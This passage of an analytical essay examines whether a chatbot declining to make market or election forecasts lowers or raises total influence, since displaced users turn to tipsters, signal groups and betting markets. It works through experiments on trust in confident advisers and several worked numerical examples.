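Unlike those experiments, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with human advisers, using reasoning questions. Participants answered a question, exchanged messages with an adviser who argued for one answer, and then answered again. Their final answers agreed 83% of the time with GPT-5 and 65% of the time with human advisers. The human advisers were ordinary participants arguing for randomly assigned answers, so a practised influencer would probably do better.

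A separate experiment compared the effect of talking with an AI to the effect of seeing a one-line hint that gave the AI's answer. In both cases, the AI contradicted a correct answer that the participant was very sure of. It persuaded participants 42% of the time in conversation and 17% of the time with the hint. Like the hint, a betting price comes without any argument, so a *k* of 1 may be too high for it.

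If every substitute agrees with the chatbot, these ratios show how high the displacement rate must be before refusing increases the push:

| Experiment | Comparison | *k* | Refusing increases the push if *d* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sah and colleagues | Confident and unsure advisers, no feedback on accuracy | 1.55 | 65% |
| Sah and colleagues | Confident and unsure advisers, feedback for a fee | 1.43 | 70% |
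| Jones and colleagues | Human adviser and chatbot | 0.78 | no rate is high enough |
| Jones and colleagues | One-line hint and conversation | 0.40 | no rate is high enough |

The first and third rows both apply when people turn from a chatbot that sounds unsure to a confident stranger. Multiplying the two ratios is crude, but it gives a *k* of about 1.2. Refusing would then increase the overall influence only if more than four-fifths of people went elsewhere.

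The ratios also measure how much people change their minds, not how much money they invest as a result. One source might lead people to invest $100 and an equally convincing one $1,000. A signal group that tells members to buy within ten minutes could well have a *k* above 2, and these experiments can't rule that out.

### Whether people punish confident mistakes

A confident source should lose influence when its forecasts fail. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) found in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* that an error hurt a witness's credibility more when the witness had been confident about it. In later experiments by MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, people chose between two witnesses to a car accident, and a witness's credibility depended on whether their confidence had matched the facts.

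The photograph experiment had a similar result when participants got free feedback. Confident advisers who were wrong received the lowest credibility ratings, and confidence no longer had a significant effect on how much the advice influenced people.

People can quickly learn to discount an AI's overconfidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had participants judge 50 times whether an AI was right, using only its stated confidence, and told them after each judgment whether it was. Participants who saw an overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds and 19% in the last ten.

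Without feedback, people may not learn at all that an AI is unreliable. In Jones and colleagues' experiment with very sure participants, an AI that had been wrong on all four earlier questions persuaded 21% of those who had seen the correct answers and 48% of those who hadn't. Among those who hadn't, an AI that had always been right persuaded 38%, and the difference between 48% and 38% could easily be chance.

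Feedback on real forecasts is slow and noisy. Suppose a tipster is right 55% of the time and an investor wants to tell this apart from coin-flipping. After *n* tips, luck typically moves the success rate by about 0.5/√*n*, so the investor needs 400 tips before the five-point difference is twice the typical effect of luck. At one tip a week, that takes almost eight years. An election forecaster may be tested only every two years.

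People also check less when a source sounds certain. When feedback on the photographs cost one lottery ticket, 53% of participants with an unsure adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Competition between sources may add to the problem. *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011) found that advisers who had to compete for customers became even more overconfident. Tipsters who compete for the people a chatbot turns away have the same reason to exaggerate their confidence.

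A chatbot that makes predictions without hedging can also lose users. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people said that confident wrong answers would discourage them from using a chatbot again.

### How far the substitutes agree

The scattered tipsters nearly cancel one another out only when there are many of them and their audiences are similar in size. If *n* equally popular tipsters each toss a coin to choose between buy and sell, the typical size of *a* is 1/√*n*, which is 0.1 for 100 tipsters and 0.5 for four. If one tipster has 90% of the followers, *a* is at least 0.8 in one direction or the other, however many rivals there are.

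Real tipsters don't choose at random. The less skilled ones on StockTwits tended to recommend shares that had recently risen, and chatbots favour companies in the news. When a share is both rising and in the news, tipsters and chatbots may well steer people in the same direction, and *a* could be much closer to 1 than to 0.2.

The formula also assumes that the chatbot would have given everyone the same answer. Suppose it would have told 700 of the 1,000 people to buy and 300 to sell. Answering would then lead to net buying of only $40,000, while a refusal that sends 600 people to one betting price would still lead to $60,000, which is 50% more. The same correction would apply to the inconsistent election answers that models gave in 2024.

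### Small markets and close races

A small amount of displaced influence can have more effect than a large amount of direct influence from the chatbot if its target is small. Suppose 100,000 people ask about Nvidia, and an answer would lead each of them to buy $100 of its shares. That $10 million is less than a thousandth of the stock's ordinary daily trading. If the chatbot refuses and 1% of the people join a signal group, each might put $200 into a tiny company that normally has $100,000 of shares traded a day. The group's $200,000 is a fiftieth of the Nvidia total, but twice the tiny company's normal daily trading. The formula correctly gives zero for Nvidia but leaves out the tiny company.

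Close local races are similar. Suppose a candidate for a town council leads by 20 votes, and a local influencer tells 500 of her likely voters that she has a 90% chance of winning. In Westwood and colleagues' voting game, turnout was 6.9 percentage points lower at those odds than at even odds. If turnout fell that much among the 500, she would lose about 35 votes and the seat. If the real effect is at most 0.8 points, the largest effect consistent with the 2014 postcard experiment, she would lose at most four votes and still win.

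When a candidate leads a statewide race by 50,000 votes, even the larger effect would change the winner only if the forecast reached about 725,000 of her likely voters and hardly any of her opponent's. A popular chatbot or a national broadcaster might reach that many people, but a local influencer would not.

Local races also have fewer forecasts to find. Someone who gets no answer about a council seat may find that nobody else has forecast it either, which would keep *d* low. But if there is only one other source, everyone who keeps looking ends up using it, and *a* is 1 or −1. That source could be a betting market where someone moved the price 20 points with about $100.

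### People who never ask, and sources that copy one another

The calculation covers only people who ask a chatbot, though many others follow the same tipsters and markets. Suppose 3,000 people who never use chatbots each buy $200 of a company's shares on a tipster's advice, while a chatbot would lead 1,000 others to sell $100 each of the same shares. Net buying is $500,000 if the chatbot answers, and $600,000 if it refuses and nobody goes elsewhere for advice. The formula gives zero for the refusal because the chatbot's users no longer trade on its advice, but the total upward pressure on the price is a fifth greater.

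This favors answering when a crowd is overexcited, because a careful forecast can offset some of the crowd's influence. But if the chatbot would also have told people to buy, refusing reduces net buying from $700,000 to $600,000, or about 14%. When most of the crowd never asks a chatbot, refusing changes the total fairly little either way.

The formula also treats *a* as fixed, but substitutes learn from one another. Suppose that, as in the scattered case, six of ten equally popular tipsters say buy and four say sell. Their followers' trades raise the price a little, and two of the tipsters who said sell take this as a sign that they were wrong and switch to buy. Agreement rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and the result from 0.24 to 0.72. If the last two also switch, the result reaches 1.2, the same as for one dominant source, although the followers believe they are hearing ten separate opinions.

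Election forecasts can converge in much the same way, because bettors, forecasters and chatbots draw on one another's numbers. A voter who checks all of them may see the same polling error repeated and mistake it for agreement among independent sources.

Copying can spread good information too. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) tested pairs of people who had to identify a target together when only one of them had strong information. Its experiment with faces supported the idea that people who know more are more confident, and that their confidence persuades others. But these partners earned money by getting the answer right together, whereas a tipster who already owns the share they recommend can profit when followers get it wrong.
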